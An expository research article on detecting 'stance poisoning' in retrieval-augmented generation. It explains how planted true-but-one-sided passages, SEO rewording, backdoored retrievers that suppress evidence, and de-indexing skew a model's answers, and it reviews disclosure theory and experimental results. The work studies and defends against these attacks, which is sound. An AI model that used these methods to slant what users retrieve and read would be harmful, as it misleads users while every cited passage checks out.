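# Detecting manipulated retrieval in RAG systems when every passage is true

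## How a retrieval system can mislead with true passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages of text and a language model uses them to answer a question. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity work this way when they search the web, and so do many specialised systems in medicine and finance. The operator can update the texts without retraining the model, and the reader can trace the answer to its sources.

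Anyone who can influence which passages a RAG system's search stage finds can also influence the answer. *Manipulated retrieval* is retrieval that someone has deliberately arranged to favour one conclusion. Per-claim fact-checking, which tests each sentence separately against outside evidence, can detect falsehoods in the passages, but it finds nothing wrong if every passage is true, however lopsided the collection. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, compare the practice to selective reporting in journalism. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, call it stance poisoning, where *stance* means whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral on the question asked.

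A hypothetical city charges drivers to enter its centre, and its council must decide whether to keep the charge. Researchers have made ten findings about it, all true.

| In favour of the charge | Against the charge |
|---|---|
| Car traffic in the centre fell by 15% | Traffic on the ring road rose |
| Buses cross the centre faster | Low earners pay a larger share of their income |
| The air in the centre is cleaner | Small shops in the centre lost sales |
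| Fewer pedestrians suffer injuries there | Collection costs consume a third of the revenue |
| The revenue paid for a new tram line | Night-shift workers have no bus to take instead |

A resident asks a RAG system, "Should the city keep the congestion charge?" The system retrieves five passages, one for each finding in the left-hand column. The language model uses them to write a fluent, accurate and well-sourced case for keeping the charge, but the resident never learns about the findings in the right-hand column.

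### From question to answer

A retrieval system searches a *corpus*, a collection of passages that may be a few thousand internal documents or a large part of the web. Before anyone asks a question, a program called an encoder turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (Vilella and Ruffo, 2025) gives the standard example with single words, in which the embedding of "king" is closer to that of "queen" than to that of "car". The encoder that Yang and colleagues used produces 1,024 numbers for each text.

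When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too. The *retriever*, the component that ranks passages by relevance to a query, then compares the question with every passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query *q* and a passage *d*, with embeddings *E(q)* and *E(d)*, it is

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\;\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two embeddings, treated as vectors, means only their directions affect the score. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1.

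A toy example with two numbers per text shows how this measure treats stance. The first number is how much a text concerns the congestion charge, and the second is its lean, positive in favour and negative against. (Real embeddings have no such labelled entries.) The resident's neutral question is (1, 0), a favourable passage is (0.9, 0.4) and an unfavourable one is (0.9, −0.4). Both passages score 0.91. The retriever ranks passages by closeness to the question, and the formula does not require a mixture of stances among the top results.

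The system takes the *top-k*, the k highest-ranked passages, and passes them to the language model with the question. Many systems first draw up a longer *candidate pool* and choose the final few from it. Yang and colleagues rank 50 documents, treat the first 20 as the candidate pool and give the model five. Wu and Saxena also use five, partly because many of their passages are encyclopedia articles of more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and more passages would slow the model down or exceed its input limit. Such a small k makes one-sided retrieval practical. With k = 5, five favourable passages fill every place, and unfavourable ones ranked sixth to tenth never reach the model.

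Commercial search engines add further steps, but a page must still be retrieved before it can be cited. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, repeatedly sent 651 questions about home internet service to the small model behind their ChatGPT data, with web search switched on. The model rewrote each question into about four search queries, retrieved 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first, compared with 3.5% of those in positions 11 to 20. All 22,315 pages it cited had come up in its own search.

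### Four routes to a one-sided result

The five favourable findings can fill the top-k results because someone planted them, wrote them to rank well, altered the retriever, or removed the other five.

A *planted passage* is one that an attacker has added to the corpus so that it will be retrieved. If a system gathers text from the open web or accepts uploads, an attacker can add one without access to the system itself. According to Wu and Saxena, a planted passage must score higher on similarity than the ordinary passages, lean further to one side, and contain nothing that gives it away, such as a false statement or an instruction to the model. Roughly three quarters of the passages in their test met both of the first two conditions.

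Planting a passage leaves investigators the most to examine, because they can inspect the passage itself. They can check when it arrived, which account posted it, and whether several passages repeat one argument in different words. Checking whether it is true doesn't help them detect the planting. Yang and colleagues had two people check 252 of the 588 documents they injected, and after review and adjudication, all 252 were found to contain verifiable claims that their sources supported.

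How easily a stranger can plant passages in a deployed system depends on the subject. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* reports a test by researchers at Fudan University, who published posts from ordinary accounts on nine websites. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google AI all cited the posts on an invented concept within seven days. On a widely discussed opinion question, whether AI will replace junior programmers, only Perplexity among those four cited a post, in 11.4% of its answers. The posts contained made-up details, so the test is evidence about getting passages into the corpus, not about misleading with true ones. The researchers also changed the topic, the amount of competing material and the type of question together, so they cannot say which mattered. Still, a congestion charge is more like the opinion question than the invented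 concept, because many pages already compete for the five places.

The owner of an existing page can instead rewrite it to rank higher, which marketers call generative engine optimization. Suppose the city's press office turns its five favourable findings into short pages headed with questions that residents ask, while the five unfavourable ones stay in the appendix of an audit report. Chen and Koudas found that, among pages of the same website, a page whose best paragraph matched users' questions one standard deviation better had 15.5% more citations. This is an association, and the study covered only commercial questions. Much of the advice that marketers sell, such as adding blocks of frequently asked questions, made no clear difference in comparisons within one website.

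When someone manipulates retrieval by rewording a page, the page matches likely queries unusually closely, and its older versions may not. A conscientious editor who wants people to find a page leaves the same evidence. The difference may be a payment that the page doesn't mention. In Daily Maverick's *We worried AI would make things up* (2026), a marketer who sells optimization services describes "top 10" lists that look independent although the company in first place funded them.

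Altering the retriever changes how passages are ranked without changing the corpus. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) did this to correct bias. They trained 120 variants of a small encoder and scored each from −1 to +1, according to which of two groups its top-ranked passage concerned. On questions whose answer could equally well be a man or a woman ("Who is a famous athlete?"), training moved the score from −0.52, which favours men, to as high as +1.00, which means only women. Light training was enough to reverse the bias with minimal loss of accuracy on a separate question-answering test. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) demonstrate a more selective alteration, in which retrievers suppress useful evidence on chosen questions and behave almost normally on the rest.

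In the city's case, the five unfavourable passages would still be in the corpus, and anyone who knew of them could open them. The manipulation would be detectable in the ranking, which would differ from another retriever's ranking of the same corpus, and in the retriever's file, which would no longer match a trusted copy. Inspecting the passages would not reveal it, because nobody has changed them.

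Whoever runs the index can also remove passages or hide them from search. Vilella and Ruffo describe the ordinary form, de-indexing, in which a page stays online at its original address but the search engine no longer returns it. The practice has a lawful use. Since a 2014 European court ruling against Google, people can ask search engines to de-index outdated or harmful information about them, and the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, contains a right to erasure.

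Removing a passage leaves nothing new in the results to inspect. The five remaining findings are old and were written in good faith by unconnected people, and each would pass any check of its origin. Evidence of the removal has to come from outside the results: an archive, a rival index, a deletion log, or a reader who remembers the audit report and notices that the system never returns it.

### Forms of misleading truth

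The five-to-nothing result is a case of *one-sided selection*, in which each passage is true and relevant but the set represents only one side. Wu and Saxena study this form of manipulation, as do Yang and colleagues. A program that labels each passage's stance can in principle detect it by counting the passages on each side.

Counting the findings on each side does not reveal the *omission of a qualifying fact*. Suppose the main bridge into the centre closed for repairs in the same year that the charge began. "Car traffic in the centre fell by 15%" is still true, but it is now much weaker evidence that the charge reduced traffic. A system could return all ten findings, five on each side, and still mislead the resident about traffic because no passage mentions the bridge. Detecting this requires enough knowledge of the subject to recognise which missing fact would change how a retrieved sentence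 should be interpreted.

A passage can also give *a true answer to a slightly different question*. The resident asks whether the charge made the city's air cleaner, and the passage reports that the air in the centre is cleaner. If the traffic moved to the ring road, the air across the whole city may be no better. Cosine similarity tends to hide this mismatch because two questions that differ by one word usually have very similar embeddings. A fact-checker that receives the passage without the question cannot detect it.

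### What a detector might have to show

"Detecting manipulation" can mean showing that a passage was planted, that a result set is skewed, or that someone intended the skew. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

To call a passage planted is to make a claim about how it got into the collection. The evidence is either records of who added what and when, or statistical signs that the passage differs from its neighbours. A planted passage may do no harm if it ends up in a balanced set. An operator could also mislead readers without planting anything, by removing unfavourable findings, and even a perfect detector of planted passages would then correctly find none.

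Whether a set of passages is skewed depends on the *baseline*, the mix that an unmanipulated system would have returned. Researchers can find it by running their system before and after the attack, as Wu and Saxena do, but someone examining a deployed system rarely has the earlier run. Yang and colleagues instead compare answers with an even balance. They score each answer +1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for neutrality, and measure how far the average over many contested questions lies from 0. The choice of comparison can change the result. Suppose a system returns four favourable passages and one unfavourable one on a question where the literature divides seven to three in favour. The set is lopsided compared with an even split, but it is about as close to the balance of the literature as five passages can be.

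Retrieved passages alone cannot prove that someone intended to mislead. A paid campaign and a charity that sincerely publishes only its favourable research can produce the same pages. Even someone who deliberately removed a passage may have had another aim, such as complying with a privacy request. Evidence of intent comes from contracts, messages and access logs, and a detector that reads only the passages can at most give investigators a reason to look for it.

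### Why ordinary bias can look the same

Yang and colleagues distinguish the noise of imperfect retrieval from content that an attacker constructs and injects, but the results can be identical. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, point out that the documents, the retriever and the language model can each introduce bias without an attacker. Their experiments concern stereotypes about gender, race, age and religion, but the same components handle questions about a congestion charge. If the city publishes a report every month and its critics publish one a year, the corpus favors the city's view before any search begins.

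The retriever may also favor one side. Before Kim and colleagues altered anything, their encoder scored −0.43 on political questions, meaning liberal passages ranked first more often than conservative ones by 43 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from the corpus, since the score doesn't separate the corpus's bias from the encoder's. An auditor who saw the same score in a deployed system, without knowing the encoder's history, could easily mistake it for tampering.

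The wording of the question also affects which passages are retrieved. In the toy case above, a neutral question gave the favourable and the unfavourable passage the same score of 0.91. If the resident instead asks "What has the congestion charge achieved?", the question shifts towards the favourable side, say to (1, 0.3). The favourable passage then scores 0.99 and the unfavourable one 0.76, and with enough favourable passages in the corpus, the top five will all be favourable. In commercial engines, the user does not control the final wording. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's rewritten queries overlapped by only 2.7% between two runs of the same question on the same day, and the cited pages by 15%. A finding against the charge can therefore disappear from the results from one run to the next, even if nobody has changed the corpus or the retriever.

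## What theory says can be inferred from a selected set of truths

The resident sees five true findings, all in favour of the congestion charge. How far they should change her mind depends on how they were chosen, which she can't tell from the passages. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the selection matters.

### One set of findings, three conclusions

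Suppose that the charge either works or doesn't, and that the resident starts undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for each. If the charge works, each finding that researchers make has a 0.6 chance of favouring it. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.4. These numbers, like all the calculations about the charge below, are illustrative and not measurements. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if the charge works})}{P(\text{evidence if it does not})}$$

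A resident who takes the five findings as a fair sample multiplies her odds that the charge works by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each finding. Her odds rise from 1 to 1.5⁵ = 7.59, a probability of 0.88.

Now suppose she knows that someone went through ten findings and picked out five favourable ones. She has learned only that at least five of the ten were favourable. That happens with probability 0.834 if the charge works and 0.367 if it doesn't, so her odds rise to 2.27 to 1 and her probability to 0.69. If she reads all ten findings, she sees that five are favourable and five unfavourable. These cancel out, and her probability returns to 0.5.

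The resident's estimate stays at 0.88 even after a fact-checker confirms all five findings. She is mistaken about how the selector sampled them, and the size of her error depends on how many findings the selector had to choose from.

| Findings the selector could choose from | Probability that the charge works, given five favourable ones |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.51 |

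A selector who can choose from 20 findings can nearly always find five favourable ones whether or not the charge works, so those five are almost no evidence that it does.

Knowing how findings were selected can reverse the conclusion they support. Four favourable findings and one unfavourable one give a probability of 0.77 if they are a fair sample. But if a selector had ten findings and wanted to show five favourable ones, it showed only four because it had only four. The other six were therefore unfavourable, and the probability falls to 0.31.

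In practice the resident only suspects selection. If one answer in ten comes from someone who shows five favourable findings whenever the ten findings include that many, and the other nine answers are fair samples, then seeing five favourable findings should raise her probability to 0.77. She has to apply the same discount to an honest system that returns the same five, because she can't tell the two apart. This assumes the five findings are separate, since five pages that repeat one study justify only 0.60.

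### Why silence can give a selector away

Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s under the name "disclosure". In their basic model, a sender can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, just like someone who manipulates retrieval with true passages. The early result was that withholding doesn't work under the right conditions.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to show what buyers can infer from a seller's true but selective claims. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. He may label the box vaguely or leave it blank, but he may not lie. If he writes "at least six apples", a buyer can reason that a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more, so the box must hold exactly six. By the same reasoning, a blank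 label means an empty box. The seller can foresee this, so he does best to write the true number.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose a good seller and a bad one make the same vague statement. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay a price between what the two products are worth. The good seller would earn more by proving his quality, so he does that instead, and buyers can then infer that the seller still making the vague statement is the bad one. In what economists call unravelling, the argument repeats for every group of sellers who make the same vague statement, until only the worst seller has any reason to withhold proof of his quality.

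Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds N pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one. In every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to whatever he hears, the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom notes that this depends on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know".

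Milgrom's second version of the model is closer to a RAG system because the buyer can take in only k of the N observations, the same limit that top-k retrieval imposes. In the equilibrium Milgrom constructs, the salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he has seen. With ten findings and room for five, a sceptical resident who sees five favourable ones can conclude only that at least five of the ten are favourable, which gives the 0.69 above. If the selector could have shown all ten but showed only those five, she would conclude that the other five were unfavourable and arrive at 0.5 without reading them. A small k therefore protects the selector, because it supplies an innocent reason for leaving findings out.

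Unravelling also requires the audience to know what the sender wants, as buyers know that a salesman wants to sell. A resident reading a RAG answer doesn't know whether the city, a drivers' association or nobody arranged the results, so she can't tell which side any missing findings would support. Grossman also limits the result to facts that are very easy to communicate and check. His counterexample is a doctor who would have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. Much of the evidence on a contested policy is also hard to communicate and check.

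### When the audience does not know what evidence exists

The apple buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom suggested letting the number of observations be random and impossible to verify, but did not pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price if released. As Gao (2022) summarises the model in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, the sender may have a single piece of evidence, and the audience knows how likely that is. Senders with good enough evidence disclose it. Those with worse evidence stay silent, and the audience can't distinguish them from senders who have none.

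The city can serve as an example. Suppose it has commissioned a study of the charge with probability p, and the study gives the charge a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The city publishes the study only if the score is better than what residents would assume on hearing nothing. At the threshold score t the city gains nothing either way, so t must equal the residents' average estimate after silence:

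$$t=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12+p\,t\cdot\tfrac t2}{(1-p)+p\,t}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad t=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

The numerator covers two kinds of silent city: one with no study, where residents expect a score of 0.5, and one hiding a score below t, where they expect t/2. If residents think a study exists with probability 0.5, the city can hide any score below 0.41. At a probability of 0.99, it can hide only scores below 0.09. At a probability of 1, it can hide nothing, which is Grossman's result.

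Knowing what information exists therefore helps protect the audience. Dye's later paper *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who find out, with some probability, whether the firm has received information at all. The more likely they are to find out, the lower the threshold below which the firm withholds its information. In the congestion charge example, it would help residents just to know that an audit report exists, even if they had never read it.

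Dye's sender has one piece of evidence, but someone who controls retrieval may have hundreds. Gao studies a sender with many observations whose audience knows how the data would normally be distributed but not how much of it the sender has. Showing only favourable observations is usually a poor strategy, because a complete data set would almost never look like that. The sender does better by omitting just enough unfavourable observations to imitate the complete data of someone with a better case.

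In the charge example, about 60% of the findings in a large literature should be favourable if the charge works, and about 40% if it doesn't. Suppose it doesn't work and there are 150 findings, 60 for and 90 against. A selector who hides 50 of the unfavourable findings is left with 60 for and 40 against, which is what an honest collection of 100 findings would look like if the charge worked. The selector needs 1.5 times as much data as the honest collector being imitated, because favourable findings are 1.5 times as common when the charge works. Gao calls this ratio the distinguishability factor and shows that, for any two states of the world, it is the only feature of the two distributions that affects how well imitation works.

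Gao notes that an observer therefore can't tell from the distribution of the published data whether anyone has left something out, unless they have some prior idea of how much data there ought to be. This seriously limits any detector that examines only the retrieved passages. It can catch a careless selector who returns five findings on one side and none on the other, but a selector who imitates a plausible literature leaves no such skew. The attack that Wu and Saxena built does leave one, because it injects the passages with the most extreme stance scores. Their filter BiasDef checks for a skewed distribution of those scores.

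Imitation has a drawback in Gao's model, because every dropped observation shrinks the published data set and the audience can see its size. Selectors with a weak case and plenty of data still gain from imitation, which harms honest senders who have little data and can't prove that it is complete. Top-k retrieval lacks even this check. If k is five, the language model receives five passages whether the selector had ten or ten thousand to choose from.

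The sender may also disclose a fact but withhold what is needed to interpret it. Gao and Lu (2024; Pingyang Gao, not the Ying Gao of the imitation model) study investors who take a position in a firm's shares and then publish findings about it. An investor always discloses any initial evidence they have, but decides strategically whether to add evidence that helps interpret it. The city does much the same if it publishes the 15% fall in traffic but omits the bridge closure.

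### A lopsided result may be the honest one

Someone who knew how many findings exist would also need to know what share of them should support each side. If the charge works, an unbiased literature splits 60 to 40 in its favour, so a system that always returned equal numbers of findings for and against would understate the evidence for it.

A detector that measures bias as distance from an even split can rate a manipulated answer as less biased than an unmanipulated one. In an example from Wu and Saxena, the question is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The unmanipulated answer is that large trials and later monitoring have established its safety. The manipulated answer is that the vaccine is generally safe but that some experts have concerns about fatigue and long-term side effects.

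Wu and Saxena acknowledge that many open questions have no objectively neutral answer. An auditor who has no run from before the attack needs another baseline. One option is the mix of passages in the corpus, but that includes anything an attacker has planted. Another is the mix in the research literature, which is harder to tamper with, but finding it takes a specialist review of each question, and researchers may have published selectively. Many questions put to a RAG system, such as whether a city should keep a charge, may not have a large enough research literature to use.

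### Bias in the input and bias from the ranking

Researchers who audit search engines have a way of locating a skew, though not of explaining it. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, separate the bias of the material that a search engine has to rank from the bias that the ranking adds. They give every item i a score sᵢ between −1 and +1 for its leaning. The *input bias* of a query is the average score of all n items relevant to it, which is what a user would see on average if the engine picked relevant items at random:

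$$IB=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

The *output bias* describes the ranked list. For each position j, they average the scores of the top j items to get B(j), and then they average those values down to position r:

$$OB=\frac1r\sum_{j=1}^{r}B(j)$$

This gives more weight to the top results, because users look at them more often and trust them more. With five results, the first accounts for 46% of the output bias and the fifth for 4%. A language model reads all five passages, so these weights may not suit a RAG system. The *ranking bias* is the difference, RB = OB − IB.

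The formulas give the following values for five histories in the congestion charge example, where a favourable passage scores +1 and an unfavourable one scores −1. In each history the system returns five favourable passages, so the output bias is 1.

| What happened | Relevant passages in the corpus | Input bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the retriever | 5 for, 5 against | 0 | 1 |
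| Someone removed the unfavourable passages | 5 for, 0 against | 1 | 0 |
| Someone planted 20 favourable passages | 25 for, 5 against | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Nobody interfered and the literature is lopsided | 25 for, 5 against | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Someone planted 5 passages that closely match the question | 10 for, 5 against | 0.33 | 0.67 |

An altered retriever is easy to detect. When many passages are planted, their effect appears mostly as input bias, and the result is identical to that of an honest but lopsided literature. When only a few are planted and they closely match the question, much of the effect appears as ranking bias, so an auditor may blame a ranking algorithm that nobody has altered. Removing passages produces no ranking bias.

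Kulshrestha and colleagues tested the method on Twitter during a week in December 2015 that included a Democratic and a Republican presidential primary debate. They ran 25 political queries every ten minutes and saved the top 20 results. For the input, they collected more than 8.2 million tweets that contained the query terms. Positive scores indicate a Democratic lean and negative scores a Republican one.

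| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Lindsey Graham | 0.07 | −0.52 | −0.45 |
| republican debate | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| rep debate | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.31 |

Most of the skew for Sanders was already in the tweets. For Graham, a Republican candidate, the ranking turned a slightly Democratic set of tweets into a strongly Republican results page. Two queries about the same debate gave different biases, and the ranking shifted them in opposite directions.

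A large ranking bias doesn't show that anyone intended it. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the tweets by number of retweets, the ranking bias for Graham was −0.45, close to the −0.52 of Twitter's own ranking. Popular tweets about him came mostly from Republican-leaning users, which accounts for most of the bias. The scores are also approximate, because they measure the leaning of a tweet's author, inferred from the accounts the author follows. For mildly partisan tweets, that leaning had little or no relation to how readers judged the text.

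The split between input bias and ranking bias is harder to compute for RAG. Twitter search first collected the tweets that contained the query and then ranked them, so the input was a definite set. Kulshrestha and colleagues warn that many modern systems rank the whole corpus directly, which makes the two biases difficult to separate. Embedding-based retrievers work this way, so the auditor has to choose a relevance cut-off. A cut-off that admits more of the unfavourable passages lowers the measured input bias and raises the measured ranking bias, even though the system has not changed.

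The language model is a third source of bias in RAG. Kim and colleagues studied how its bias combines with those of the corpus and the embedding model, and found a linear relationship in six language models. The models differed in how strongly they responded to bias in the embeddings. The same skewed passages can therefore produce a strongly slanted answer in one system and a mildly slanted one in another, so the answer alone is a poor guide to what happened in retrieval.

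### How often chance produces a one-sided page

Even if an auditor knows that the true baseline is an even split, five passages will sometimes all fall on the same side by chance. If each passage is drawn independently from a balanced pool, the probability of this is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%. Because no result from five passages can be more extreme, a detector that only counts stances in a single set of five can't get its false alarm rate (the share of unmanipulated cases it flags) below 6.25% on such pools unless it never flags anything. If it also flags four-to-one results, the rate is 37.5%.

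Looking further down the ranking helps distinguish balanced pools from imbalanced ones. Suppose a question is flagged when 15 or more of 20 retrieved passages fall on the same side. This flags about 4% of questions with a balanced pool and about 80% of questions with a pool that is 80% favourable. The rate is the same whether an attacker caused the imbalance or the literature really leans that way. If 80% of an unmanipulated pool is favourable, a set of five passages will be entirely favourable 33% of the time.

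Retrieved passages aren't independent draws, so one-sided sets can be either rarer or more common than the textbook 6.25%. If the corpus contains only the ten findings about the charge and the system picks five different ones at random, the set is all favourable or all unfavourable in 2 of 252 selections, or 0.8%. The wording of questions has the opposite effect. Suppose half of all questions use words that match a pool 80% in favour and the other half match a pool 80% against. The results are balanced over all questions, yet on a third of the individual pages all five passages take the same side. The two debate queries on Twitter suggest that wording effects are real, although they don't show how large the effects would be in a RAG system. An auditor has to estimate the false alarm rate from unmanipulated queries on the system being audited, because the 6.25% figure could be wrong by a factor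 of five or more in either direction.

### Why most alarms may be false

The share of a detector's flags that are correct also depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 1% of queries are manipulated, and a detector flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 queries, it flags 80 of the 100 manipulated ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, are correct.

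Nobody knows what share of queries are manipulated, and it surely varies by subject. If it were 10%, as it might be for a product that marketers compete to promote, 64% of flags would be correct, assuming the detector catches 80% of manipulated queries and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If only 1% of queries were manipulated, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags from 14% to 45%, while raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% would raise it only to 17%.

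Honest but lopsided literatures raise the false alarm rate further, because they produce the same imbalance the detector looks for. If one honest question in five has a literature that leans 80 to 20, the rule that flags 15 or more of 20 passages on one side will flag about 1,590 of those questions and another 330 honest questions with balanced literatures. Even if the rule still catches 80 of the 100 manipulated queries, only 4% of its flags are correct.

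A flag with a 14% chance of being correct can still be useful because it raises the probability of manipulation fourteenfold. A person could reasonably spend ten minutes checking it, but an operator who automatically deleted every flagged passage would mostly delete honest ones. Requiring a second detector with the same error rates to agree would raise the figure to 72% if the two detectors' errors were independent. Two programs that count stances won't have independent errors, since the same lopsided literature would cause false flags in both. The second detector has to use a different kind of evidence, such as the dates on which the passages entered the corpus.

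## Experiments on how one-sided true passages change answers and readers

A resident who treats five hand-picked findings as a fair sample becomes too confident that the congestion charge works. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether one-sided passages have a similar effect on a language model's answers, and whether people who read those answers change their minds.

BadRAG, a 2024 paper, describes an early attack of this kind. Its planted passages influence an answer only when the question contains a chosen trigger. In one version, Selective-Fact-as-an-Attack, the passages steer the sentiment or stance of the answer by presenting only some of the facts. Yang and colleagues call it the closest forerunner of the attack they study, but note that it did not separately measure how the mix of stances among the retrieved passages changed. *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says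 that BadRAG also assumes an attacker who knows the internals of the system, and that it changes the sentiment of answers more than the views they express. In later experiments, attackers use no trigger, have no inside knowledge, and can only add passages to the corpus.

### When planted passages fill the top five

Wu and Saxena built a benchmark from 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages. They used a language model to write one-sided passages for each question, and planted 1, 5 or 10 of these in the corpus. They ran the attack once in each direction, "negative" and "positive"; the labels don't imply that either side is right. The table gives results for the negative direction and a retriever with no defence. Results for the positive direction differ by at most 0.01.

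| Planted passages per question | Planted share of the top five | Share of the top five that was ordinary and relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A single planted passage can fill at most one of the top five places, a share of 0.20, so a share of 0.19 means it reached the top five for about 95% of questions. With five planted passages, the average number of relevant Wikipedia pages in the top five fell from 3.2 to 0.3. Planting ten passages instead of five made little difference, because planted passages already filled nearly all the places.

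The benchmark probably makes the attack easier than it would be on a subject many people have written about. The planted passages address the question directly, while a Wikipedia page covers a whole topic, often at length. Wu and Saxena also ran the attack on a collection of Reddit discussions with roughly 50 ordinary passages per question, where it shifted the answers much less.

To measure how far an answer moved, they need a number for its lean. They take a set of passages with differing views on the question and find the direction in which the embeddings of those passages vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. If **E** is the table of embeddings, with one row per passage, that direction is the vector of length 1 that satisfies

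$$u=\underset{\lVert u\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{E}u)$$

The *polarization score* of any text *d* on the question is then its position along this direction:

$$PS(d)=u\cdot E(d)$$

Supporting and opposing passages tend to fall on opposite sides of the average, with neutral ones near it. The shift caused by an attack is the absolute difference between an answer's scores with and without the attack. Wu and Saxena report the average shift as a percentage of the typical distance of an unattacked answer from zero, so 100% means that the average shift equals that distance.

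| Model that wrote the answers | 1 negative passage | 10 negative passages | 1 positive passage | 10 positive passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 140% | 100% | 178% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67% | 132% | 92% | 203% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 122% | 36% | 201% |

Wu and Saxena conclude that a larger model is no safer. Their results with ten planted passages support this, since GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the three models, shifted about as much as the others. With one planted passage, however, it shifted only about half as much as the others or less. A stronger model may be better at weighing one partisan passage against four ordinary ones, but it can't do this when the ordinary ones never reach it.

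Most of the slant in the passages carried over into the answers. With ten positive passages, the average score of the retrieved passages moved by about 0.16, and the score of the DeepSeek model's answers by about 0.12. The standard prompt included instructions to think critically about the material. They did not prevent the shift, but because they were part of the standard prompt, the results can't show how much larger it would have been without them.

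On a third dataset, the shift reached 454%, but the answers moved a shorter distance than on the Wikipedia questions. The percentage is large because the shift is divided by the unattacked answers' distance from zero, which was only 0.013 on this dataset, compared with 0.060 on the Wikipedia questions.

Absolute differences also count random variation as movement. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and changes in opposite directions don't cancel out when only their size is counted. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated this variation in *Topic-FlipRAG*, a study of opinion manipulation. On a scale from 0 to 2, the stance of answers changed by an average of about 0.24 with no attack and 0.49 with one, so roughly half of the raw change under attack was noise. Wu and Saxena reduced the problem by generating three answers per question. Noise may still account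 for part of the shift they measured with one planted passage, but it doesn't explain why the shift is larger with ten.

Wu and Saxena tested whether the polarization score captures stance by comparing it with ratings of support and opposition from another language model, GPT-5.2. For passages on 50 questions, the rank correlation was 0.896, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Their own reading of the passages agreed, but they leave open how large a shift a person would notice or act on. An automated fact-checker rated the planted passages as at least as well supported as the ordinary ones.

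### When most of the passages are still genuine

Yang and colleagues planted fewer passages relative to the number of competing ones and measured stance directly. They asked five questions on each of 42 contested topics, 210 in total. The corpus contains 51,898 documents from a general question-answering collection, along with short arguments for and against from the debate website ProCon. They added two, four, five or seven one-sided documents per topic, all in favour in one version of the corpus and all against in the other. Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than those in Wu and Saxena's test, wrote the answers from the top five documents, and GPT-5 mini labelled each answer +1, 0 or −1. The table gives the average label, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

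| Planted share | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 (+0.014 to +0.215) | −0.129 (−0.234 to −0.019) |
| 11.9% | +0.230 (+0.124 to +0.335) | −0.197 (−0.301 to −0.086) |
| 14.4% | +0.297 (+0.187 to +0.409) | −0.234 (−0.343 to −0.119) |
| 18.9% | +0.373 (+0.260 to +0.483) | −0.325 (−0.429 to −0.215) |

These scores measure distance from an even split. A separate run on the same questions with no planted documents averaged +0.043. Against that baseline, the strongest attacks moved the score by about +0.33 and −0.37. A change of 0.33 over 209 valid answers equals about 69 answers moving one step, from opposing to neutral or from neutral to supporting. The evidence for the weakest attack in favour is less convincing, because its confidence interval contains +0.043. The steady rise with the number of planted documents is better evidence of an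 effect than any single row.

The "planted share" has an unusual denominator. For a topic *t* with *N_t* original ProCon documents and *n* planted ones, it is

$$r_t=\frac{n}{N_t+n}$$

averaged over the 42 topics. It leaves out every document from elsewhere in the corpus, including the neutral Wikipedia documents on the same topic. The largest attack in one direction used 294 documents. That was 18.9% of the ProCon material on an average topic, but less than 0.6% of the whole corpus.

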